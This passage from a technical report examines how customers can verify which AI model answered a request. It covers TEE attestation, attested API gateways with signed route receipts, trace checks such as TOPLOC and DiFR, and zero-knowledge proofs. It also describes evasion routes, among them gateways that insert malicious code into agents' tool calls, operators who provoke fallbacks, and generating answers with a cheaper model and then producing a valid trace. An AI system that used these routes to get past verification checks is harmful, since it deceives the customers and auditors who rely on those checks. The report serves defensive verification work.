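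To prevent this, the honest server generates a key pair in its protected memory, and the processor signs the public key together with the measurement. The insurer then encrypts its prompt so only the holder of the private key can read it. When the key belongs to the TLS connection itself, engineers call the method remote-attestation TLS. Xie and colleagues explain that a fresh nonce and the bound key together tie the evidence to the connection in use. Without the nonce, the provider could replay evidence from before it changed the server.

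The insurer's software also has to check the evidence. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, supplies a proxy program that does this in the customer's own environment. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how the proxy works with AMD processors. It sends a nonce, checks the processor's evidence itself, has an NVIDIA service check the GPU's, and compares the measurements with an approved list. It refuses the connection if anything differs. With Intel processors, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token valid for only a few minutes. Cohere's app also shows a verification badge, but an insurer that looked only at the badge would again be trusting Cohere's own claim.

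An answer that arrives over the protected connection is good evidence for the insurer at that moment, but not for anyone else, because the insurer could have edited its log afterwards. If the server signs the answer inside the TEE, an outsider can check it later.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes such a record for research funding decisions. It contains hashes of the original application, the complete model input and the output, along with the measurement, the attestation report, a trusted timestamp and the output itself. In simplified form, the evidence is

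*A* = Sign_CPU(*M* ‖ nonce ‖ time)

*B* = *E* ‖ Sign_TEE(*E*)

where *M* is the measurement, which covers the weights, scoring rules and prompt template. *E* is the record, which includes *A*, and *B* is the signed version that an auditor receives. The TEE signs with a key that it creates for that session, and the attestation report certifies this key.

An insurer could keep the same kind of record for disputed claims, so that a year later an auditor could confirm that the approved model had read the archived file and that nobody had edited its answer. Bicakci stresses that the record does not show whether the answer was fair or correct.

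There is no established format for such records. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, March 2026) proposed one that combines the model's identity, hashes of the input and output, and details of the attestation. It was an individual's draft, due to expire on 2 September.

### What the protection costs

Early tests of attested language models on ordinary processors were far too slow for commercial use, but protected GPUs have removed most of the slowdown. In 2025, Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on NVIDIA's H100 and found that protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with a single request.

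*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the performance overhead of confidential computing on newer hardware. It compared each workload with protection on and off, keeping everything else the same, on a single server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs.

| Model and software | GPUs | Workload | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
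| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 4 | 32 requests at once, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 8 | 32 requests at once, 2,048-token answers | about 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 8 | 32 requests at once, 256-token answers | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, patched SGLang | 1 | 1 to 32 requests at once, 256-token answers | under 1% |
| Qwen3 8B, standard SGLang | 1 | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
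| Qwen3.5 9B, standard vLLM | 1 | 8 requests at once | 33% |

The largest losses come from software that nobody has adapted to confidential mode. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. The patched version removes the wait by moving the copying to a separate worker.

Confidential mode slows vLLM because it adds about 12 microseconds to each command that the processor sends to the GPU, and vLLM sends about 185 commands for every step of text generation. Together, these add about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands. In a synthetic test, bundling a whole step into one command cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

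When a model is divided among several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them also takes time. Most of this delay occurs while the model reads the prompt, so long answers spread it over more tokens. An insurer that wants one-paragraph summaries of long claims files would therefore see a relatively large slowdown. In a separate test of MiniMax-M2.7 with 256-token answers, the loss rose from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. The loss also depends on how the provider divides the model. With a division that needed less traffic between GPUs, the loss for Qwen3.5 397B fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range of prompt lengths.

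Asad and Grunseid found that protection slowed copying data to a GPU from 51.6 gigabytes a second to between 3.5 and 10, depending on the test. At those speeds, 140 gigabytes of weights would take 14 to 40 seconds to copy instead of about three. A provider would notice the delay if it started new servers all day to follow demand, but not if it left them running for weeks. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the time needed for attestation or for starting a confidential machine.

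For a well-configured service on a single server, a loss of 1% to 3% seems too small to be a good reason to refuse attestation.

### Private inference and proof of the model

Most companies that sell attested inference sell it for privacy, meaning that only the approved software can read the prompt. This is different from guaranteeing model identity, which means that a particular set of weights produced the answer. The encryption works the same whichever weights the server loads, so a provider could keep its privacy promises while serving the wrong model.

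Tinfoil offers both guarantees for open-weight models. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice as other providers that use TEEs to stand out from competitors. Using TEEs doesn't guarantee even privacy. In a recent experiment, a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to many providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference.

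In September 2026, Cohere announced an encrypted version of Model Vault, its service for hosting models on servers reserved for one customer. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the aim was to keep customers' data hidden from both Cohere and the cloud companies. The service's attestation covers the firmware, operating system kernel, inference software and container policy (the rules for which packaged programs may run), as well as the GPU's firmware and driver. Every response includes a certificate that an application can check.

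Cohere's list does not include the weights. The measurement would cover them only if they were among the measured files or the measured software checked their hash, as Tinfoil's does. Cohere says that the code is open source and that outsiders can rebuild it to get the same measurements, so a customer could look for such a check in the code. An insurer that cares about model identity should ask for the hash of the weights and find out which code enforces it.

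The largest providers are further behind. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon Bedrock offered attested inference through its API, although both companies rent out suitable hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI had not documented such a service either. *Beyond Training* judged that companies could adapt their existing systems if a regulator required attested inference within two or three years.

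OpenAI has since begun testing Private Inference with a small group of customers, chief executive Sam Altman announced on 25 November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). It processes encrypted prompts in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". The Chinese news site Ifeng described it as an alpha version with no published price (*OpenAI测试“私密推理”*, 2026). OpenAI promotes it as a way to keep customers' data from OpenAI itself, which is different from proving which model answers.

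Microsoft started earlier but has moved slowly. *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* (Russinovich, 2024) set out the company's design in September 2024. Nearly two years later, the conference slides *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026) still listed the service as a preview, and only for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Bicakci describes the same service as running a language model, which doesn't match Microsoft's listing. Microsoft lists the service's benefits as encrypted prompts, anonymity for users and transparency. Virtual machines with protected H100 GPUs are generally available on Azure, however, so an organisation with the necessary engineers could build its own attested server for an open-weight model.

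Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference but has not released a service based on it. Its 2025 paper covers only keeping the model confidential while it runs. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that attestation in such a system has to work in both directions. The model's maker checks the server before releasing the key that decrypts the weights, and the customer checks the server before sending a prompt. NVIDIA's *Scope* describes a similar design for running a maker's encrypted weights in an environment the customer controls.

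If the approved software accepted only weights that Anthropic had authenticated, a reseller couldn't substitute a cheaper model without failing the insurer's check.

The data protection scheme that Anthropic announced in September 2026 stores data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys, according to 凤凰网. This gives the customer control over stored data but no evidence about the model.

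### Who could still forge the evidence

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in Intel or AMD, usually together with NVIDIA. According to Song, this means trusting the chip maker's root keys, its firmware, and the hardware's resistance to side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing. A company that misused the root keys could make a false report look genuine. For most customers, that is probably a smaller risk than an unchecked provider, since a chip maker gains little from helping somebody pass off a cheap model as the one requested.

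Physical access to the server is a more serious weakness. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that use a device attached to a server's memory. The first two worked only with an older type of memory. *TEE.fail*, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also works on current Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek reported that it also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which depends on the processor's attestation.

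Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that the company's technology is not meant to prevent such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) stated that the company had no plans to mitigate them, for the same reason.

This exclusion matters more for model identity than for many other uses of TEEs. A bank that rents a cloud server mostly worries about remote intruders and curious administrators, but a customer who suspects model substitution is worried about the provider, which may own the building that houses the server. Having a separate company house the machines, as Imamura recommends for audits, would help here too.

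*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the direct links between GPUs. NVIDIA's next generation encrypts both.

A customer also has to check who decides whether a server passes. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes one party, the key-release authority, responsible for the reference values and the rules for checking evidence. If the provider has this role, it could approve a server that loads the wrong weights.

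### Mixed chips, large clusters and frequent updates

Many providers would struggle to attest all their traffic. Song points out that GPU attestation doesn't cover Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. A provider that runs one model on several types of chip could attest only the answers from the supported chips. Customers who insisted on attested answers would have fewer servers available, so they would probably hit rate limits sooner.

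Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different servers, so the data has to pass through the processors on both sides. This affects very large models and services that split the work between servers. Asad and Grunseid expect it to make such systems harder to build, but they didn't measure the overhead, so their figures of 1% to 3% may not hold for a model spread across several machines. Each machine also needs its own evidence, because a single unchecked machine could alter the calculation.

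Any change to the measured software changes the measurement, so the customer has to update its list of approved values each time. If the insurer approved each release by hand, an urgent security fix could cut off its claims assistant until someone had reviewed the code.

Cohere automates this step for customers on AMD servers. It publishes each new set of approved measurements as a signed release recorded in a public log, and the customer's proxy checks the signature before installing the release. The signature identifies the publisher, but it can't show that the new software is harmless or still enforces the same weights. An insurer that accepts every release automatically relies on someone else to read the code.

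Public logs make it riskier for a provider to release a bad version unnoticed, because the release stays on record. Miller describes how an auditor can compare a server's certificates with the published fingerprints of its source code, even long afterward. Microsoft is building a similar log that records code and measurements for its own services before deployment. To cover model identity, the entries would need to include the hash of the weights, so a customer could look up which weights a server was committed to on the day it answered.

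## Gateways that can prove which route they took

Attested weights are little use to an insurer whose gateway never sends the request to the attested server. The gateway reads the traffic, chooses the route and logs the reason for its choice. If it sends a question straight to a cheaper backup, it can log a false timeout at the first provider, and the insurer has no independent record to check the log against. The gateway can also put false token counts on the bill.

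### How real gateways behave

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 gateways, which they call routers, in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They sent an AI agent's requests through the gateways, along with planted credentials that nobody else had any reason to use.

Nine gateways, one paid and eight free, altered the model's tool calls to insert malicious code. Seventeen used the planted credentials for Amazon's cloud, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. Two gateways misbehaved only under certain conditions, so a short test could have missed them.

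These figures are a poor guide to established gateways. Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) notes that most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, that two open-source templates dominated the free part, and that the study left out enterprise and invite-only services. The study also looked for malicious code and stolen credentials, not substituted models. An insurer that uses OpenRouter or runs LiteLLM itself can't treat the rate of nine in 428, about 2%, as its own risk.

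In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten unnamed commercial gateways. They trained classifiers to recognise 24 models by how each reasons and lays out its answers, then measured what share of a gateway's answers looked like the advertised model's. For GPT-5, OpenAI's own API scored 97%. Of the nine gateways with a GPT-5 result, five scored between 89% and 97%, and the others 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%.

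The lowest scores are a good reason to suspect substitution, but a gateway that added its own instructions to each request might also score badly, because the classifiers were trained only on data from official APIs. Billing was mostly accurate. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices and reported token counts implied, and the other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more.

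A gateway can also become malicious without its operator's knowledge. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway appeared in March 2026 on PyPI, the public site from which developers install Python software, and collected credentials from the machines that ran them. Separately, a flaw in LiteLLM let any logged-in user make the gateway send its provider keys to an address the user chose. The fixes came out in August, and Crosley reports that versions from 1.97.0 on are outside the affected ranges for this and ten other published flaws.

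The most direct remedy would be for providers to sign their answers. Liu and colleagues propose a signature that covers the model name, the tool calls and a nonce from the customer, so that any change in transit would be detectable. Crosley reports that Liu's team found no major provider that offers this. Guan's scheme would also let a gateway that legitimately edits an answer sign a record linking the edited version to the provider's original.

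Until providers cooperate, the evidence has to come from the gateway. A dishonest operator can sign a false record, so two designs from 2026 move the part of the gateway that handles requests into a TEE, where the operator can't change it unnoticed.

### A contract for each request

Wang and Tian split the gateway in two. The operator's ordinary servers manage customer accounts and quotas, and see requests and answers only in encrypted form. A program in a TEE decrypts each request, calls the provider and signs a record of what happened. The customer's software checks the program's measurement against the customer's own list of accepted measurements before sending anything, so the operator can't force the customer to accept a new version of the program.

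The measurement identifies the program but not the rules it followed for a particular request. Wang and Tian could have built the rules into the program, but then every new price or provider would have changed the measurement. Instead, the rules arrive with the request, as a contract:

*C* = (*R*₀, *R*, *F*, *k*, *h*)

Here *R* is the set of routes the gateway may use, and *R*₀ is the set it may try first. Each route specifies a provider, a model name, an account and an address. *F* lists the permitted fallbacks and the failures that allow each one. *k* is the maximum number of attempts, and *h* is the hash of an agreed price list.

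The operator signs a policy in the same format, and the program keeps only what both sides allow. Suppose route A is Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud and route B is the same model on Google's:

| Rule | Insurer allows | Operator allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First route | A | A or B | A |
| Fallback from A to B | After a timeout or server error | After a timeout or rate limit | After a timeout |
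| Maximum attempts | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If A returns a rate limit error, the insurer gets an error too, because it never agreed to a fallback in that case. If the two sides share no starting route, or their price lists differ, the program rejects the request before it contacts any provider.

The operator can therefore narrow the insurer's choices but not widen them. It could still refuse every route except the one it prefers, but the insurer would see either a failed request or a narrower contract than the one it asked for.

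### Five possible traces

The program records each attempt in order, with its route, the address it reached and the outcome. The customer's software accepts this trace only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The first attempt used a permitted starting route.
- Every attempt used a permitted route, and any server it reached was at an address that route allows.
- There were no more than *k* attempts.
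- Each move to another route followed a failure that allowed that move.
- The last attempt succeeded.

Wang and Tian illustrate these conditions with a contract that starts at A and allows B only after a retriable failure at A, such as a timeout.

| Trace | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A answers | Accept | A is the starting route |
| A times out, then B answers | Accept | A timeout allows the move to B |
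| B answers | Reject | B may not come first |
| A fails with an error that isn't retriable, then B answers | Reject | This failure doesn't allow a fallback |
| A times out, then B′ answers | Reject | B′ has the same provider and model as B but a different address |

A check against a plain list of approved routes would have passed the first four traces, because they use only A and B. In one test, Wang and Tian tried to hide a failed attempt, as an operator might, by removing the failure at A from the record and keeping the answer from B. The checking software rejected the record because B now appeared to have answered first.

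Like OpenRouter, the program switches routes only before any of the answer reaches the application. If the connection breaks after that, the request ends without a signed record, so a confirmed answer always comes from a single route.

### What the receipt covers

When an answer is complete, the program signs a receipt. It covers the contract, the trace, the token counts the provider reported, the charge, and a hash of the whole answer. The customer's software hashes the text it received and compares the two hashes. It also works out the charge for itself:

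charge = (*p*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − *n*_c) + *p*_c *n*_c + *p*ₒ *n*ₒ) / 1,000,000

where *n*ᵢ is the number of input tokens, *n*_c the number of those that came from the prompt cache, and *n*ₒ the number of output tokens. Each *p* is the matching price per million tokens.

Suppose the listed prices per million tokens are $10 for input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. A claims question with 20,000 input tokens, 15,000 of them cached, and a 500-token answer should cost 9 cents: 5 cents for uncached input, 1.5 cents for cached input and 2.5 cents for output. If the gateway charges 15 cents, the insurer has signed evidence of the overcharge. A gateway that added 62.8% to its published prices, as one of the ten in Lin and colleagues' study did for GPT-4o, could not hide the markup from a customer with such receipts.

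The token counts still come from the provider. If the provider reports 700 output tokens for a 500-token answer, the program will calculate and sign a charge for 700 tokens.

The operator can also withhold a receipt, since its servers carry all the traffic, leaving the customer with an answer but no confirmation of where it came from. Wang and Tian recommend that applications wait for a valid receipt before they do anything irreversible. An insurer's assistant could show the employee a draft decision as it arrives, but shouldn't pay the claim until it has verified the receipt. The insurer should also store its own copies of the receipts, because the design doesn't guarantee that the operator's archive is complete.

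A receipt can reveal the text it covers when that text is easy to guess. If an outsider knows that an answer was either "Claim approved" or "Claim denied", they can hash both and see which one matches the receipt. An insurer should therefore protect receipts for short, predictable answers as carefully as the answers themselves.

### How far Wang and Tian tested it

Compared with a plain gateway, the design added 0.442 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile response time (the time within which 95% of requests finish) when handling one request at a time. With 32 requests at once, that response time rose from 2.7 to 4.2 milliseconds. The peak rate fell from 13,500 to 10,650 requests a second, so an operator with busy servers would need about a quarter more capacity.

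These measurements come from a single Apple computer with a simulated provider and no TEE. They include encryption, contract checks and signatures, but not the delay of moving data in and out of protected memory.

Wang and Tian also ran a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE for cloud servers. At the 95th percentile, checking the attestation took about 5 milliseconds and setting up the encrypted session took about 4, each once per session. The prototype then completed 30 live requests to a model named `gpt-5.5`, and the customer's software accepted a receipt for each. A typical answer took more than three seconds, so a user would hardly notice a few milliseconds of checking.

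Each of the 30 requests had only one permitted route, so none could fall back. Wang and Tian tested fallback in seven scenarios with simulated providers and deliberate failures. These tests are reasonable evidence that the program follows its rules when failures are clear-cut. They are weaker evidence about live providers, whose failures can be ambiguous, because the contract can help only if the program first classifies the failure correctly.

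Restarts are another practical drawback because the program keeps provider keys only in protected memory. After a restart, it can't serve an account until the owner of the keys has checked the new instance and uploaded the keys again.

### Fallbacks that the operator can cause

The contract specifies which failures permit a fallback, but the operator can cause some of those failures because the program in the TEE sends its packets through the operator's machine. Suppose B is cheaper for the operator than A, and the contract allows B after a 10-second timeout at A. The operator can hold back the packets to A for 10 seconds. The request to A then really does time out, so the program calls B and signs an accurate trace showing that A timed out and B answered, which the insurer's software accepts.

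Wang and Tian acknowledge that network delay can trigger a permitted fallback in this way, though it can't create one that the contract doesn't allow. So the insurer's best protection is to list only backups whose answers it would accept.

It could also limit fallbacks to errors that the provider sends, such as a 503. These travel inside the encrypted connection between the TEE and the provider, so the operator can't forge them. But the insurer would then have no backup when a provider stops responding. An operator that shares the account could also still trigger a fallback by using up the rate limit with other traffic, which would cause a genuine 429.

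Receipts at least make this abuse easier to notice. If A times out on 1% of the insurer's direct calls but on 12% of its calls through the gateway, the insurer has reason to ask the operator why.

### A relay that leaves requests unchanged

AEGIS, a system from Xie and colleagues, puts much less into the TEE. Its protected program only forwards requests and answers, without changing their content. Customers have to trust 851 lines of code. By the researchers' broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway.

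A short program is easier to audit. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in copies of the code and asked two AI coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten, OpenAI's Codex found eight, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. The test is small, and real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, but few customers could review the larger gateway.

A request passes through AEGIS as follows:

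1. A small program on the customer's computer checks the TEE's measurement, and sends nothing if the check fails.
2. The TEE asks the operator's ordinary server which account to use. This message never includes the text of the request.
3. The server replies with an account, its key, and the name of an approved destination.
4. The TEE looks up the address for that name in a list that is part of its measured code, and forwards the request there.
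5. The answer returns through the TEE, still unchanged.

The operator therefore can't send the request to an address it controls or change the model name. In one test, the researchers had the server label a request with a different model from the one the customer had specified, and the provider still received the customer's model name.

The operator still chooses the account, and a provider such as OpenAI may serve different models to different accounts under the same name. The customer could therefore get a weaker model even if AEGIS relays everything faithfully. Wang and Tian's contract covers this case by making the account part of the route.

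AEGIS also has no contract specifying when a fallback is allowed. It can retry a failed request through another account before any of the answer has arrived. But it can't replace Claude with GPT, because it can't change the model name or convert between companies' formats. The application would have to send a new request, which at least leaves the decision to the customer's own code.

The two systems produce different evidence. With AEGIS, the customer can be sure during the connection that nobody has altered the traffic, but has no signed receipt to show an auditor later. Xie and colleagues note that they could add one.

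AEGIS has had more testing with live providers. It completed all 100 requests to each of the services from OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google. For a small request on Nitro hardware, it added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay without a TEE added 3.7, so the TEE accounted for about 2. The delay grows with request size, and a request of 4 megabytes, such as one with several scanned pages, took an extra 183 milliseconds.

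AEGIS seems the better fit for an insurer that has one approved model and doesn't need a backup from another maker, because the insurer has to trust so little code. An organisation that relies on fallback, or must account for its choices later, needs something closer to Wang and Tian's contracts.

### What the provider did with the request

A route receipt proves which endpoint the gateway called and which model name it requested, but not which weights ran. If the provider ran a smaller model than the one requested, the trace, charge and hash would still pass. For example, the receipts for Wang and Tian's 30 live requests show only that the gateway requested `gpt-5.5`.

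The receipt is most useful when the maker of a model also serves it. The program in the TEE checks the provider's TLS certificate, so a receipt that shows Anthropic's address gives the insurer about as much assurance as calling Anthropic directly. The insurer still has to trust Anthropic, but no longer has to trust the gateway.

A receipt that names a reseller is less useful, because the reseller may pass the request on. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that a request can cross several gateways, while the customer typically configures only the first. The first gateway's trace ends at the second one's address, so to follow the request further, the insurer would need a receipt from every gateway along the way.

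Gateways that run in TEEs are already on sale, but their receipts vary in what they cover. OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference* describes a signature over a hash of the request, a hash of the answer and the time. The design has no list of attempts and no fallback contract, so a customer who wants to know how the gateway chose a provider has to study its code.

Phala describes a gateway that verifies the provider before forwarding a request, then signs a receipt for the route. If the provider's server is attested and its evidence includes a hash of the weights, such a receipt could connect the route to the model. Tsyrulnikov's proposed format for attested answers could supply the provider's part of the evidence. According to a revised draft from July 2026, a receipt is only evidence, and someone still has to check the server's attestation.

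Customers of the gateway RedPill, for example, could easily confuse the two kinds of protection. RedPill runs its gateway in a TEE for all of its more than 250 models, but only the models that Phala hosts run in a TEE themselves. A customer who requests a closed-weight model from another company gets an attested gateway, but the provider runs the model outside a TEE.

In May 2026, even the models that Phala hosts under the label "TEE" got the lowest rating in *Is private inference real yet?*, an audit of private inference services. They got it because their servers ran development software that let the operator log in. The audit concluded that no check on the customer's side could make up for this.

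## Checking the computation itself by repetition or cryptographic proof

A gateway's receipt can trace a request only as far as the provider's address, so evidence about what ran there has to come from the computation itself. A verifier who has the model's weights can repeat part of the work and compare the results. If the weights are secret, the provider can instead supply a cryptographic proof that the answer was computed from them. Repetition already takes little computing. Generating proofs became much faster in 2026, but it still takes far more computing than producing the answer.

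### Comparing traces of the calculation

A model turns each token into thousands of internal numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. Different models produce very different activations even when they write the same word. A provider could therefore store the activations for a verifier to recompute and compare later, but the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B alone produces 4,096 of them per token, which take up 8 kilobytes.

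Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, reduce this to about 8 bytes per token:

1. At every 32nd token of the answer, the provider finds the 128 largest activations in the last layer and notes their positions.
2. It calculates a polynomial that passes through these 128 points and stores only the coefficients, which take 258 bytes in all.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and finds its own 128 largest activations.
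4. It evaluates the polynomial at those positions and compares the results with its own values.

Suppose there were only two activations to store, 5 at position 3 and 13 at position 7. The line *y* = 2*x* − 1 passes through both points, so the provider stores 2 and −1. A verifier whose largest activations are also at positions 3 and 7 gets 5 and 13 back. If its largest are at positions 4 and 9, the line gives 7 and 17, which are unlikely to match the verifier's own values.

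Different machines running the same model round differently, so TOPLOC allows for small differences. It uses the largest activations because rounding mostly affects the small ones. Computers store these numbers in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent for the rough size and a mantissa for the digits. TOPLOC rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas, on a scale from 0 to 127, differ by a mean of more than 10 or a median of more than 8.

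In tests on different GPUs and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model caused at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose its thresholds after analysing some of the same measurements, so TOPLOC could do worse on hardware they didn't try.

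For Llama 2 13B, recording the trace took the provider 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds. Checking is quick because the verifier can process a finished text all at once, while the provider has to write it token by token. SVIP, an earlier method that checks activations with a small trained model, took only 5.6 milliseconds but wrongly rejected 3% of honest results and missed 4.4% of substitutions. It also needs a trusted party to train the small model and keep a secret from the provider.

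TOPLOC has trouble distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit calculations when the hardware or software differs. It also doesn't show how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model, then run the finished text through the promised model to get a valid trace. This could still save money, because processing existing text costs much less than generating it.

### Repeating the random choices

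Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check the tokens themselves. Their main method, Token-DiFR, relies on the seed that determines a model's random choices. Many serving programs give each possible token a score, add random noise and pick the token with the highest total:

*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* *g*ᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature and *g*ᵢ is the noise. A verifier with the same seed can generate exactly the same noise, so an honest provider has almost no freedom in what it returns. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and calculates, at each position,

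δ = *z*(verifier's token) − *z*(provider's token)

Suppose the model scores "covered" at 2.0 and "excluded" at 1.5, the seed gives them noise of 0.1 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the answer should be "excluded". An honest provider whose hardware shifts the scores by 0.01 still gets "excluded", and δ is zero. A 4-bit copy that scores the words at 2.3 and 1.4 picks "covered", and δ is 0.3.

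One gap of 0.3 proves little, since rounding can also change a token when two totals are nearly tied. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest machines. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. With minor faults, more than 95% often still matched, so detection takes many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with up to 30 billion parameters. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit copies with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens, or about a page of text. Detecting when the model's working memory of the conversation was stored in 8 bits was harder and usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. This is still clearly better than statistical tests of the outputs, which often miss 8-bit copies.

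The hardest part is deciding which differences to accept from an honest provider. With the 30-billion-parameter model, a standard Hugging Face program differed from vLLM about as much as the 8-bit memory setting did. The researchers left the Hugging Face program out of their main set of honest machines because including it would have meant tolerating that setting too. Even without it, the basic test couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the provider and verifier used different types of GPU, though it could when their hardware and software matched.

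A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations as TOPLOC does. The provider and the verifier use the same random matrix to compress thousands of activations into a few numbers, and the verifier measures the distance between the results. The method detected 4-bit copies from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens, so the researchers recommend using both DiFR methods where the stakes are high.

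Token-DiFR adds no overhead for the provider, but the provider has to accept a seed and disclose how it picks tokens. At temperature zero, token selection isn't random, so a customer with the weights can check an open-weight provider today without its help. But a dishonest provider could pass this check by serving the real model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other settings.

An ordinary customer of a closed-weight model can't use either DiFR or TOPLOC. To repeat the calculation, the insurer would need the weights of Claude Fable 5, any hidden instructions and the full text of the model's private reasoning. Anthropic has all of these and could use such methods to check its own servers. One DiFR test simulated a bug that ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens, the same general kind of fault that put Thai characters into Claude's answers in 2025. An auditor could also run the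 checks if Anthropic trusted it with the weights and the customer trusted its report.

### Proving one matrix multiplication

A cryptographic proof lets the insurer check the answer without the weights. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices of weights by activations, so a single small multiplication shows how a proof works. Suppose the provider's secret weights and the input are

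*W* = (2 1; 0 3) and *x* = (4, 5)

where the semicolon separates the rows of *W*. The correct result is *y* = *Wx* = (13, 15).

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights *W*. Like a hash, the commitment fixes the weights without revealing them, so the provider can't change them later. It also lets the provider prove facts about the hidden weights, which an ordinary hash isn't designed to do.

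After the provider has stated its result, the customer picks two random numbers, say *r* = (3, 7). The provider uses them to combine the rows of *W* into one row, *rW* = (6, 24), and proves that this row matches the commitment. The customer then checks that

*r* · *y* = (*rW*) · *x*

Both sides equal 144. If the provider had claimed (13, 16), the left side would be 151 and the check would fail. The false result (20, 12) would pass, because 3 × 20 + 7 × 12 is also 144, but the provider could have chosen it on purpose only if it already knew 3 and 7. Real systems pick the random numbers from a range so large that a lucky guess is practically impossible.

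The check takes much less work than the multiplication when the matrices are large. Applying a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix to 1,000 tokens takes about 17 billion multiplications, while calculating both sides of the check takes about 25 million.

So far the proof leaks information, because (6, 24) is a combination of the secret weights. With a second set of random numbers, the customer could solve for all four. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this with a random mask. Before it learns *r*, the provider commits to a mask such as *m* = (50, 9) and states that *m* · *x* = 245. It then reveals only the sum *rW* + *m* = (56, 33), and the customer checks that

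(56, 33) · (4, 5) = 144 + 245 = 389

The mask is new each time, so (56, 33) reveals nothing about (6, 24). In a full proof, the results of the inner layers stay hidden too, because otherwise a customer could work out the weights from enough inputs and results.

The customer doesn't have to take part in every check. The provider can derive the random numbers from a hash of its commitments and the answer, so that anyone can check the finished proof later. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, write this final check as

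Verify(*A*, *x*, *y*, Com(*W*), *π*)

where *A* is the model's public architecture, *x* the prompt, *y* the answer, Com(*W*) the commitment and *π* the proof. The verifier accepts if some set of weights matches the commitment and makes the architecture produce that answer.

### What a full proof costs

A real model has many layers, and some of its steps are not multiplications. Proof systems usually handle those steps by looking up values in public tables. The provider also has to commit to a huge number of intermediate results, so generating the proof takes far longer than generating the answer.

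In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved the calculations of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Gong and colleagues report that proving the largest model's calculations took under 15 minutes and produced a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

Later papers disagree about zkLLM's figure of 803 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter model. Ong and colleagues list it as the time to check a proof, whereas Karvonen and colleagues and Song list it as the time to produce one. The second reading is almost certainly right. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model at 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

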